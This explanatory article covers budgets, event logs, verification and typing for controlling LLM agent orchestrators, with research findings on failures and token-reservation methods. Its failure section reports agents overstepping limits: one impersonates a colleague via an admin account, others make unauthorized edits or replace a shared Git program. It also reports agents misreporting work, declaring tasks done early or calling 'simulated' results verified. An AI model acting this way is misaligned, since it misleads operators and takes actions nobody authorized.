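# Budgets, Event Logs, Verification and Types for Controlling LLM Agents

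## What an agent orchestrator does and how runs fail

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and continuing. An agent orchestrator is the program or model that decides which agent runs next, on what input and with what limits. Software teams use orchestrators for jobs too large for a single agent, such as searching a whole codebase for security holes or translating it into another programming language. These runs are long and expensive, and they fail often enough that engineers have proposed four kinds of tools to control them: budgets that limit what a run may consume, append-only logs of everything that happened in it, verification of results and actions, and type systems that reject certain kinds of faulty programs before they run. Much of the evidence on all four comes from 2026 preprints,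 many by small teams that tested their own systems.

Software around the model, called the harness, runs the agent loop. It combines the instructions, the task and the history of the run into one text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The model answers with either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as reading a file or sending a message. The model can't read the file itself, so the harness reads it, adds the contents to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words. Providers charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called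 its context window.

An orchestrator delegates parts of a task to workers, each an agent with its own loop and context, and collects what they return. Workers usually return only a final report, so the orchestrator does not see how they produced it.

Suppose a web service has twelve source files that handle requests, and its developer wants to know whether any of them answers a request without first checking who sent it. A missing authentication check lets a stranger read or change other people's data. The developer gives an orchestrator 100,000 tokens for the whole job. The orchestrator starts three workers, gives each one four files to audit, and gathers their findings. It may then open a pull request, a proposed change to the code that other developers review before they merge it. Reading files changes nothing, so the pull request is the only step that affects anything outside the run.

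### Who holds the plan

In the older design, a model holds the plan. An orchestrating agent reads the list of files, starts a worker, reads its report and decides turn by turn what to do next. Every report goes into that agent's context. In the newer design, the plan is a script, an ordinary program that contains the loops and branches and stores intermediate results in its variables. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added this design as "dynamic workflows", released as a research preview on 28 May 2026 according to Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows*. The model, Claude, writes a JavaScript script for the task, and a separate program executes it.

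Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the feature's documentation, describes three functions that do most of the work. `agent()` starts one worker with a written instruction and returns its result. `parallel()` starts a set of workers at the same time and waits for all of them. `pipeline()` runs a worker for each item in a list; a primer on SkillsMP adds that when there are several stages, each item moves through them at its own pace, so that one file can be under review while a worker is still auditing another. The audit of the twelve files could look like this:

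```javascript
const groups = [files.slice(0, 4), files.slice(4, 8), files.slice(8, 12)]

const reports = await parallel(groups.map(group => () =>
  agent(`Audit these files for missing authentication checks: ${group}`)))

return reports.filter(Boolean)
```

The first line divides the list into three groups, the middle statement starts the three workers and waits, and the last line discards empty results and returns the rest. Only the workers, not the script, have direct access to files and the command line, and their tool calls go through the same permission checks as any others in the session. By default, at most 16 workers run at once, and a run can start no more than 1,000 in total.

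The plan is moved into code because an agent that plans and executes a long task in a single context has three weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026). It may declare the job done early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when judging them. It also loses track of the original goal, especially once the harness starts summarizing the history to save space, because a summary can omit a constraint such as "don't do X". The post comes from the vendor and gives no rates for these failures, but the argument does not depend on exact rates, because a scripted loop over twelve files visits all twelve. In *Dynamic Workflow*, Teknium copied the design for another system, Hermes Agent, and singles out moving the plan into code, rather than using more workers, as the part worth copying.

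A scripted run is harder to adapt than one directed by a model. If a worker discovers that the real authentication logic is in a thirteenth file, an orchestrating model can assign a worker to read it, but a script continues as written unless its author anticipated the case. The user also can't give new instructions partway through the run. The script still contains any planning errors made by the model that wrote it, but a person can read the script beforehand and refuse to run it.

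Nobody seems to have compared the two designs directly. The closest study is *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested three coding agents on 354 tasks, with and without workers. Claude Code used its workflow scripts, while in OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code the main agent delegated directly. On LoopsBench, which had the longest tasks, workers raised the share of tasks that Claude Code solved from 7.1% to 21.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of small repairs to existing code, they lowered it from 83% to 59%, while Codex stayed at 71%. Token use rose to between 1.41 and 3.31 times the level without workers, and runs mostly took longer. Each product used its own model, and the team ran each setting only once per task, so the results don't establish whether it is better for a script or a model to hold the plan.

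### What goes wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the taxonomy that most later studies start from. Six expert annotators examined traces (complete records of runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified fourteen failure modes. The full dataset has 1,642 traces, most labelled by a language model. About 44% of the failures concern specification and system design, where agents disobey the task, repeat steps or do not recognize when to stop. About 32% are misalignment between agents, such as when one fails to ask for a missing detail or acts against its own stated reasoning. The remaining 24% are verification failures, where agents finish too early, skip the check or check incorrectly.

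These proportions come from older models, and even newer figures would need careful interpretation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such a distribution describes the tasks, systems and permissions of one study and is not a base rate for current coding agents. The failure modes are also symptoms that can have different causes. When Wang and colleagues applied the same taxonomy to 95 failed runs, 44 fitted "incorrect verification". The original faults in those 44 runs included wrong decisions, invented facts and instructions garbled between agents, so a verifier would have had to check something different in each case.

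In the newest large count of failures, also by Li and colleagues, two annotators read each of the 1,062 runs with workers enabled. They found 804 instances of coordination failure in 650 of the runs. Of these instances, 33.2% involved shared files and environments, 29.0% poor supervision of workers after delegation, 28.5% poor division of the work, and 9.3% information that did not reach the agent that needed it. The team looked only for coordination failures, so these shares do not replace those of Cemri and colleagues. For choosing controls, it is more useful to group both sets of findings under five headings.

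Runaway loops and spending are the simplest of the five kinds of failure. A weak agent repeats itself until the harness stops it. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, 43% of one small model's failures were runs that hit the iteration cap, while stronger models mostly failed by producing wrong output. Delegation can waste more. The most common pattern in the count by Li and colleagues, with 154 instances, was an orchestrator that spent so much on parallel work that too little remained for the essential part. In one run, Claude Code had to rebuild tailspin, a tool that highlights log files. It sent workers to investigate ten areas of the program's behaviour, added critics, and reached the deadline with code that did not build. Codex solved about as many tasks with workers as without them, but used 24.12 million tokens per solved task with workers, compared with 7.69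 million without.

A run can also lose state in less dramatic ways. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) tracked 9,016 tasks that an orchestrator gave to workers while answering difficult web-search questions. Of these, 634 ended in an error and 498 were still running when the orchestrator gave its final answer, together 12.6% of the total. Roughly nine in ten of the errors came from networks and model providers rather than the agents. Accuracy was 76.0% when no worker had failed and 47.7% when five or more had, but harder questions probably need more workers, so more of them can fail.

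In a Kimi Code run from the study by Li and colleagues, the orchestrator had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. It split 22 subcommands among 20 workers and waited for the whole batch, assuming they had two hours. At the deadline, five workers had written their code to the shared folder but had not reported back, one important command was missing, and nobody had tested the whole program. It passed 92 of 440 tests. Restarts can also leave a worker with edits it has no record of. When a worker in Claude Code stalls, the harness restarts it without the transcript of the first attempt, but Anthropic notes that any files the first attempt changed stay changed.

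The most damaging failures may be wrong results that pass as finished. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 failed runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In one case, a verifier remarked that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, they never removed the error completely. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model, Claude, annotated the traces, which were older, without a human check of its agreement. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found similar problems in recent models. It recorded 12,712 failures in 800 analyses of research agents, and two of the five most common patterns were letting critical flaws through and leaving adverse evidence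 unaddressed. Faults in execution and engineering accounted for only 7.9%.

Such errors also spread. *OrchestraBench* (2026) injected faults into a chain of arithmetic tasks given to an agent running on Sonnet 4.6. When a tool failed outright, the agent did the calculation itself and recovered every time. When the fault was a polluted context, a pair of conflicting results or a premature action, the agent never recovered, and the mistake carried through every later stage. The test had only 30 runs per fault, and recovery from tool failures fell to 70% when the same chain was presented as a loan-approval process. The contrast is still plausible, because an agent can see that a tool has failed but gets no such signal when a number is wrong.

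The harness itself can produce a wrong result. Wang and colleagues found that a provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness still printed a final answer that no agent had given. The short audit script above has a similar weakness. If the second worker fails, `parallel()` puts an empty value in place of its result, and the last line discards it. The developer receives a list of findings on eight files, with no sign that the other four were never audited. Anthropic's sample script also ends by discarding empty values.

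Some hand-offs fail because the data is in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) tested AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, with a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, and found that 57% of its failures on a set of mathematics problems were format errors, in which the system produced no answer because a model's output did not fit the required form. Checking a worker's output against a schema, a machine-readable description of the required format, catches these errors. Better models make fewer of them, but mismatches between agents remain. In a run of Kimi Code, one worker wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Hand-offs can also fail when the data is in the right format. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports a classification that includes missing data, references that drift from their original meaning,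 and tasks sent to an agent that can't do them.

The last kind of failure is an action that nobody authorized. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and never changed the name back. It sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Smaller unauthorized changes are common. *WorldBench* found that collateral edits, which are changes outside the task, made up a substantial share of failures for every agent. In one of the runs that Li and colleagues studied, a worker replaced the shared system's Git program, and other processes then used the replacement. The failure counts don't show how often agents do real harm in this way. In 92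 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system, because the benchmarks ran in sandboxes.

According to *Agent Mesh* (2026), orchestration frameworks typically respond to these failures with a retry after an error, a limit on the number of steps and a timeout. The step limit and timeout eventually stop a runaway loop, but none of the three checks what a result contains or whether anyone permitted an action. More specific mechanisms now exist for each failure.

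| Failure | How it could appear in the audit | Mechanism aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway loops and spending | One worker rereads the same file until the 100,000 tokens are gone | Budgets, with limits for the run and for each worker |
| Lost or unexplainable state | The orchestrator crashes and nobody can tell which files the workers had finished | Event logs, from which a program can rebuild the run |
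| Wrong results accepted as finished | A report declares all twelve files safe after a worker has read eight | Verifiers, and gates that hold a result until a check succeeds |
| Malformed hand-offs | A worker returns a paragraph of prose where the next step needs a file name and a line number | Schemas and types for the data that agents exchange |
| Actions nobody authorized | A worker with orders to read a file edits it, or a pull request goes out that the developer had not allowed | Checks before each action, and types that limit which effects a program can have |

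## Token and cost limits on a single agent

Because the harness sends the whole context with every call, later calls in a run usually cost more than earlier ones. The cost of a run is the sum over all its calls, plus whatever the tools charge:

```
cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tool costs
```

Suppose a worker starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions, each turn adds 500 tokens of file contents and replies, and every call resends all the earlier text. Ten calls send 32,500 input tokens, while twenty send 115,000. Doubling the length of the run multiplies its input by about three and a half, so a loop that is cheap for ten turns can become expensive if left running overnight. Providers lower the bill, though not the number of tokens, by discounting input they have recently processed. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) puts Anthropic's price for this cached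 input at a tenth of the normal price.

### What each limit bounds

A harness can limit several quantities, and none of them can stand in for all the others.

| Limit on | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | How often the agent loop repeats | The cost of each turn |
| Time | How long the run can occupy a machine or keep a user waiting | The spending of a fast loop |
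| Calls | How often the agent uses the model or a particular tool, such as web search | The size and price of each call |
| Tokens | How much text the model reads and writes | Tool fees, and the price difference between input and output |
| Money | The bill, if the harness has the right prices | Time, and any repetition that costs little |

The same iteration limit can allow very different amounts of spending. In Khan's tests, the AutoGen framework ran the same task with a limit of four turns on two models. The average run cost $0.0017 with GPT-4o mini and $0.049 with Claude Haiku 4.5, about 28 times as much. A token limit controls spending more closely, but not exactly, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. At the GPT-4o prices that Khan gives, $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, 30,000 tokens can cost from $0.075 to $0.30, depending on how many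 are output tokens.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) combines the limits in a single specification, the tuple (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). For a worker in the authentication audit, the input specification I would describe the list of four files, and the output specification O would describe a list of findings with file names and line numbers. The skill set S would contain only the tool for reading files. The resource constraints R would set a budget for each resource, say 30,000 tokens and 10 iterations, and the temporal constraint T would set a duration of ten minutes. The success criteria Φ would require findings or a clean result for all four files. The termination conditions Ψ list the events that end the contract whether or not the worker has succeeded, including running out of any one resource.

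Every contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated (a limit was reached first), expired or terminated from outside. Recording the state lets an orchestrator distinguish a worker that finished from one that ran out of tokens after two files. The definitions conflict only when a worker uses exactly its budget, which satisfies the constraint but also meets the condition for a violation.

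Ye and Tan reviewed eight agent frameworks. All eight had iteration limits and timeouts, and seven fully supported token limits. They found no framework with a built-in monetary budget.

### Overruns in practice

Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. The system had no stop conditions or budget, and its developers noticed only when they received a $47,000 bill.

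Khan, an independent researcher, compiled the largest collection of such cases, with 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest loss in the catalog was about $2,150, much less than the $47,000 case, though many reports give no amount. One user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days because the step that summarizes a long history kept repeating. In another system, a model that monitored the agents took in up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

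Khan selected GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars that either offered a budget option or had an issue about runaway spending. Khan searched their issues for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. These are the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight clusters by mechanism. The largest are retry loops (27 entries) and missing or wrong cost figures (22). Others include contexts that keep growing (13), frameworks without a working spending cap (12) and workers that collectively overspend after delegation (11). A second person sorted the same entries independently, with only moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many incidents fit more than one cluster, as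 when a framework ignores a retry limit and the agent then retries forever. Agreement was good only for cost figures (0.78) and for images or other media that inflate the context (0.65), so the ranking of the other clusters is uncertain.

Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. That does not directly validate the figure of 63, which comes from Khan's separate, coarser sorting.

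The catalog shows that overruns recur in many independent projects, but it can't show how common they are. Khan selected projects partly because they had budget problems, and nobody knows how many runs those projects completed without trouble. The catalog also can't show how often limits succeed, since an overrun that a limit prevented produces no bug report. To reduce the selection bias, Khan examined 20 other projects that ranked highly by stars alone and found candidate entries for the catalog in 12 of them. One person classified all the issues in this check, often from only the title and first comment. The check supports the claim that the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't show how often runs go over budget.

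### Telling the model its budget

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to state it in the prompt. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes an example of such a prompt. The agent is told its total budget at the start and, after each step, how much that step used and how much remains. Before each step, it must also state how many tokens it is about to use. Only the model's output counts against this budget, so the operator still pays separately for the input.

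An agent that is told its budget may respond by combining several requests in one step or writing a shorter answer. But nothing forces it to comply, and Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their prompts.

Models are also poor at predicting how much budget they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repairs and warehouse management. It then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time, requiring the model at every turn to give a range for how much more budget it would need or declare the task impossible. Models underestimated more often than they overestimated in all twenty combinations of model and setting. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible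 more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and they typically did not declare it impossible until the last fifth of the run.

Late warnings can still save tokens. When Lin and colleagues simulated a rule that stopped a run once the model's output marked it as impossible, the rule saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs. It also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, which lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings would be somewhat smaller in live use, because asking for an estimate at every turn also uses tokens.

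In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their own capabilities into cheap, reusable artifacts. Many used all their tokens before submitting an answer, so the harness stopped them. When the stated budget stayed the same but the harness no longer enforced it, some agents improved substantially. But most weak results stayed weak, so running out of tokens was often not the main problem.

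### Checking after a call and reserving before it

The harness has to enforce any limit that must hold regardless of what the model does. Usually, it adds up the reported usage after each call and blocks further calls once the total reaches the cap. *Orchestrator hardening primitives* documents such a check in Bernstein, an orchestrator for coding agents. Bernstein warns the operator at 80% of the budget, begins to shut down inessential work at 95%, and stops the run at 100%, but its default budget is unlimited. Even with a cap, the orchestrator can't recover the cost of a request it has already sent.

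This kind of check limits the overrun to roughly what one call uses, which can be large. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

Before a call, the harness can calculate an upper limit on the token count, because it already has the input and can set a maximum length for the output. In a reservation, the harness sets this amount aside before the call, refuses the call if too little remains, and corrects the balance afterwards. Ye and Tan argue that some overshoot is unavoidable because the harness learns the token count only after the call. That is true of the exact count, but a reservation needs only the upper limit.

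Suppose an audit worker has a cap of 30,000 tokens and has spent 24,000. Its next call has 3,500 input tokens and may produce up to 4,000 output tokens. A check after the call sees that 24,000 is below the cap and lets the call proceed, so the worker can end at 31,500. A reservation requires 7,500 tokens, finds only 6,000 left, and refuses:

```python
reserved = estimate_input(prompt) + max_output    # 3,500 + 4,000
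if reserved > remaining:                          # 7,500 > 6,000
    raise BudgetExceeded
remaining -= reserved
reply = call_model(prompt, max_output)
remaining += reserved - reply.tokens_used         # settlement
```

The last line is the settlement, which returns the unused part of the reservation. When a call fails, Khan's implementation keeps the whole reservation, which may waste some of the budget but can't cause an overrun. To enforce a cap in money, the harness multiplies each of the reservation's two parts by its price.

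The refused call might have fit within the cap, since a reply of only 2,000 tokens would have brought the worker's total to 29,500. Lowering the maximum output to 2,500 tokens would make the reservation fit exactly, but the reply might then be cut off. The harness also needs to hold back enough tokens for a final call. Otherwise, a worker that has read all four files may have none left to report what it found.

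The guarantee itself is simple arithmetic. The harness subtracts every reservation before the call and never lets the balance fall below zero, so spending stays within the cap as long as no call costs more than its reservation. According to Khan, this depends on four conditions:

- The estimate of the input is never too low.
- The provider respects the maximum output.
- The provider reports usage correctly.
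- Prices do not change during the run.

### Estimates, hidden tokens and usage reports

To count input tokens exactly, the harness needs the provider's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Khan measured a delay of about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call for this method. A faster method estimates the count from the number of bytes in the request, since a token normally covers at least one byte. However, the provider may add its own text, such as descriptions of the available tools. In the worst case Khan observed with Anthropic's models, the real token count was 1.88 times the byte count, so the default estimator for those models doubles the byte count.

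Such caution makes reservations much larger than the eventual cost. Khan gives 4 to 6 times the actual cost as the normal range for the default method. Across 5,190 calls, the mean ratio of reservation to actual cost was 6.2 and the median was 2.5, so a minority of calls had very large reservations relative to their cost. An estimator that adapts to earlier calls reduced the median to 2.1, and using the provider's tokenizer brought reservations close to the actual cost.

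When a single agent makes one call at a time, settlement returns the unused part of each reservation before the next call, so over-reservation matters mainly near the end of the budget. In one test, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a $0.05 cap. The harness allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, and the agent spent $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the money unused.

Reasoning models create a larger problem because they produce hidden tokens while working out an answer, and providers charge for them. Khan estimates that these models produce 5 to 50 times as many hidden tokens as visible ones, and warns that the `max_output_tokens` setting does not limit the hidden tokens. A reservation can then be too small, or has to be very large to be safe. This problem arises only if a model's output limit excludes reasoning tokens, so an operator has to check the provider's documentation before relying on a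 reservation.

Settlement also depends on the provider's usage report. Khan lists four reports from users of the Pydantic AI framework in which usage figures were missing or wrong. If the client cancels a stream, the final count may also never arrive. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each level of reporting error. With correct reports, no session exceeded its cap. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions exceeded their caps, and the average overshoot across all 1,000 sessions was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, and the average session spent more than twice its budget.

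Checking the provider's billing records after every third call reduced the average overrun at that last level from 138% to 23%. If the operator never returns unused reservations to the budget, the cap holds even when the usage reports are wrong, but the agent uses up its budget several times faster than its real spending would.

### What the comparisons measure

Khan tested a Rust reservation library against five existing setups on a task that makes an agent retry repeatedly. Each run used Claude Sonnet 4 with a cap of $0.02. All five setups exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, while the library exceeded it in 0 of 30.

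This contrast is better evidence about the mechanisms than about the products. Three of the setups, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited only the number of steps, not spending. The other two, a cost-tracking callback and the LiteLLM proxy, checked spending after each call and so allowed one call too many. The 30 repetitions add little evidence because Khan set the models to produce nearly the same output each time. Khan acknowledges this and relies more on 160 runs with varied output, in which the library never exceeded the cap and never refused a call that it should have allowed.

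A system can also stay under a cap by doing no work. In a second comparison with a cap of $0.0054, the library refused the first call when run with Claude Haiku 4.5, so it spent nothing.

A four-line Python counter using the same estimator also had 0 overshoots in 30 runs. The software that Ye and Tan wrote for their contracts matched it in another test. For a single agent, the important step is reserving budget before the call, which a developer can do in any language. The Rust library's type system prevents a program from copying or reusing a budget, which becomes relevant when several agents share one.

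None of these tests measures how a budget affects the quality of the work. Ye and Tan come closer with an experiment on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote Python code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes, both using small Gemini 2.5 models. With a contract, the pair used 90% fewer tokens per problem on average (3,461 instead of 34,606) but solved 37 problems instead of 42.

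The two conditions differed in more than the token budget. The contract allowed 3 rounds of revision and 50,000 tokens, while the comparison allowed 6 rounds and unlimited tokens. Agents under contract were also told their budget in prompts and received updates on what remained. Since they used only about 7% of their token budget on average, the cap can rarely have stopped them. The saving probably came from the prompts and the lower limit on revision rounds, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

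The average without a contract also depends heavily on a few very long runs. The standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens without a contract, twice the mean, and about 3,200 with one. Limits made token use much more predictable, which may matter more to an operator than the average saving. The loss of five solved problems was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with only 70 problems the test could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

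### Controls that providers offer

Khan's mid-2026 survey describes limits that providers offer on single calls and on accounts. For a single call, OpenAI's `max_completion_tokens` sets a maximum length, while its `reasoning_effort` setting and Anthropic's `thinking.budget_tokens` control how much a model reasons. For an account, OpenAI has spending limits for organizations, and Anthropic has them for workspaces, which are subdivisions of an account. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, a budget rule can cut off access when spending passes a threshold.

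These controls are stronger than a counter in the harness because faulty client code can't bypass them. But they are also coarser, and according to Khan, none of them can give one agent in a session its own cumulative budget or add up spending across several providers. The 30,000-token cap on an audit worker therefore has to be in the harness, with the provider's limit as a backup if the harness fails. Providers could partly fix this by letting clients reserve tokens in advance or stop a reply midway and keep the partial text. Ye and Tan list both features as missing.

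Reducing reasoning saves money but can lower accuracy. On 50 logic puzzles, Ye and Tan's agents solved 70% without extended reasoning, 76% with low effort and 86% with medium effort. The time limit also rose, from 30 to 60 to 90 seconds, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

### Finding unbounded loops before a run

A budget stops a runaway loop only after the loop has used it up. Static analysis can find some of these loops earlier by examining the code without running it. General static analysis tools often miss them, because an agent loop may not look like a loop in the code. For example, a developer can register a tool in one file and a rule for returning to the model in another, and the framework connects the two when the program runs.

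In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built IAL-Scan, an analyzer that reconstructs these connections for eight Python frameworks. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stored state and limits, then builds a graph from that description. It searches the graph for cycles that can repeat a costly action or keep enlarging the context, and checks whether a firm limit covers each one. An exit that depends on the model's output is not enough, nor is a limit on an inner agent that an outer loop can keep restarting.

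For example, if the model in an assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and every attempt makes the context longer.

The analyzer found 340 suspicious cycles in 6,549 public repositories. GPT-5.5 dismissed all but 74 as harmless, and two of the researchers read the code for those and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. All 68 lacked a firm limit on the repeated path, although all eight frameworks provide some way to set one. Unlike Khan's catalog, this study covers a known number of projects, and less than 1% of them were affected. That figure is based on code that could loop forever, not on loops that anyone observed. The analyzer also misses some cases. Hou and colleagues found 7 more real failures when they reviewed 239 other locations flagged by a coding agent or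 by direct prompting.

The filtering step is the least reliable part. The search for cycles gave the same 340 candidates each time, but GPT-5.5 kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures in two repeat runs. Three other models kept between 41 and 54. A developer checking a single project could skip the filter and read all the candidates, but would find four false alarms for every real failure.

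Even a perfect analyzer of this kind would not replace a budget. Some typed workflow languages go further and guarantee that every program eventually ends, but a loop limited to 1,000 turns can still use up a worker's 30,000 tokens long before it ends.

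## Dividing a budget among several agents

Once an orchestrator delegates work, a cap on each agent no longer limits the whole run. Three workers capped at 30,000 tokens each can use 90,000 in total, and ten can use 300,000. Ye and Tan therefore add a conservation rule that limits the combined consumption of all agents in a run to the parent's budget.

```
c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B
```

Here B is the budget and each c is what one agent has used. The rule applies separately to each resource, such as tokens, calls or money, whether the agents work in turn or in parallel. Deadlines don't add up this way, because three workers running in parallel can all use the same ten minutes.

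An orchestrator can't check this rule in advance because it doesn't know how much the workers will use. It can check a stricter rule, that the workers' allocations add up to no more than B. If every worker then stays within its allocation, total consumption can't exceed B. But the orchestrator has to reject some plans that would have stayed within budget, such as giving three workers 40,000 tokens each out of 100,000 because none is expected to need more than half of its allocation. A worker that starts its own workers must divide its allocation by the same rule.

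### Allocating and reassigning

Before dividing the budget, Ye and Tan hold back a reserve, typically 10–15%, for coordination and unexpected costs. In the authentication audit, the orchestrator could keep 10,000 of its 100,000 tokens and give each of the three workers 30,000. Equal shares make sense when nobody knows which part of the job is hardest. If one group of files is twice as long as each of the others, shares in proportion to length would be 45,000, 22,500 and 22,500. The workers could also request their own amounts, each up to a cap. But Lin and colleagues found that models usually underestimate what they will need, so some requests would probably be too small.

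Workers that finish early return what they have not used. Suppose one worker finishes its four files after 12,000 tokens:

```
available = reserve + unused allocations of finished workers
          = 10,000 + (30,000 − 12,000)
          = 28,000
```

The other two workers still hold 60,000 tokens between them, 12,000 have been spent, and 28,000 are available, for a total of 100,000. The orchestrator might give 18,000 of the available tokens to a worker with unusually long files and keep 10,000 to combine the reports. It must then deduct the 18,000 from the pool. Ye and Tan's formula has no term for this deduction, so an orchestrator that applied it again unchanged could allocate the same tokens twice.

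### Zero violations and one overrun

Ye and Tan tested the allocation rule on 50 topics, with and without contracts, using a research pipeline in which one agent gathered material, another analysed it and a third wrote the report. The contracts divided at most 100,000 tokens among the three agents and allowed the first agent six web searches, and each agent was told its budget.

None of the 50 trials had a conservation violation, even though in one of them, the overrun mentioned earlier, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000. A "violation" here means that the allocations add up to more than the budget, which the orchestrating program can always prevent by refusing to hand out more than it has. But it can't prevent an agent from exceeding its own allocation if, as in this system, the monitor checks token use only after each call. Had the allocations added up to 100,000 and the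 other two agents used theirs in full, the run would have used 116,000. Ye and Tan do not give the total for that trial, so it is unclear whether the run also broke the rule on consumption.

In the same experiment, several language models judged the quality of the reports. The variance in quality was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but much of the difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. When Ye and Tan left that run out, the variance was only 1.4 times lower, and they put the probability of a real reduction at 88.5%.

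Parallel workers can draw on the same balance at the same time. This creates a problem that doesn't arise in a pipeline, where agents work one after another as these three did.

### Two workers and one balance

Workers with fixed, separate shares can't interfere with each other's budgets, but workers that draw on a common pool can. The pool might hold the reserve and the tokens that finished workers have returned. Suppose it has 10,000 tokens left and two workers are each about to make a call that will use 7,000. Both read a balance of 10,000 and go ahead. Together they spend 14,000, which is 4,000 more than the pool held.

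```python
if pool.remaining >= estimate:          # both workers see 10,000
    reply = await call_model(prompt)    # the other worker runs meanwhile
    pool.remaining -= reply.tokens_used
```

While one worker waits at the second line for the model to respond, the program runs the other. A model call can take many seconds, so the second worker can pass the check before the first has subtracted anything. This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the timing of parallel steps. The code works correctly with one agent, so testing it that way won't reveal the fault. If each worker instead subtracts 7,000 from the balance it read earlier and writes back the result, the pool shows 3,000 tokens remaining even though the workers have overspent it.

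The simplest remedy is a lock, which only one worker can hold at a time. If each worker takes the lock before checking the balance and releases it only after recording the cost, the race can't happen. But the workers then call the model one at a time, which removes most of the benefit of running them in parallel.

An atomic reservation avoids this by holding the lock only briefly. A worker takes the lock, checks the balance, subtracts an upper estimate of the tokens the call will use, and releases the lock before calling the model. A single agent reserves budget with the same kind of estimate. In the example, one worker reserves 7,000 tokens and the other finds only 3,000 left. According to Khan, maintainers post this fix in the issue threads about such overruns.

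Cautious estimates are a bigger problem when several agents share a pool, because parallel workers hold all their reservations at once and can reserve tokens that none of them will use. A worker whose call is refused may therefore do better to wait than to stop. If the first call uses only 2,000 tokens, the balance returns to 8,000 and the second call fits.

### Charging every ancestor

Delegation over several levels can cause agents to exceed a limit even without a race condition. Suppose an audit worker with 30,000 tokens starts two helpers and gives each a limit of 20,000. Each helper can stay within its limit while the two together use 40,000.

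*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that manages agents much as an operating system manages processes. The runtime counts each agent's usage against that agent and all of its ancestors. When a helper uses 5,000 tokens, the totals for the helper, the worker and the orchestrator all rise by 5,000. Once the two helpers have used 30,000 between them, neither can continue, because the worker's limit covers both. Total usage therefore stays within the parent's budget even if the children's allocations add up to more. The disadvantage is that one helper may use up tokens that the other still needs.

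The runtime offers both a quick check and a reservation. The quick check rejects a call that can't fit but sets nothing aside, so by itself it would still allow the race. For a model call, the runtime reserves one call and the maximum number of input, output and total tokens. It stores the reservation in a database before contacting the provider, so that a crash doesn't erase it. Settlement depends on what happened to the call:

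- If the runtime can establish that the call never started, it releases the reservation.
- If the call finished, it charges the measured usage.
- If the call may have started but the outcome is unclear, it charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement.

The last rule ensures that a call the provider has billed still counts against the budget after a crash. Copying an agent could also get around the limit. If a user restored a second copy of an agent that had 20,000 tokens left, the run would gain an extra 20,000 tokens. Zhang's runtime prevents this by reserving the copy's budget against its current parent.

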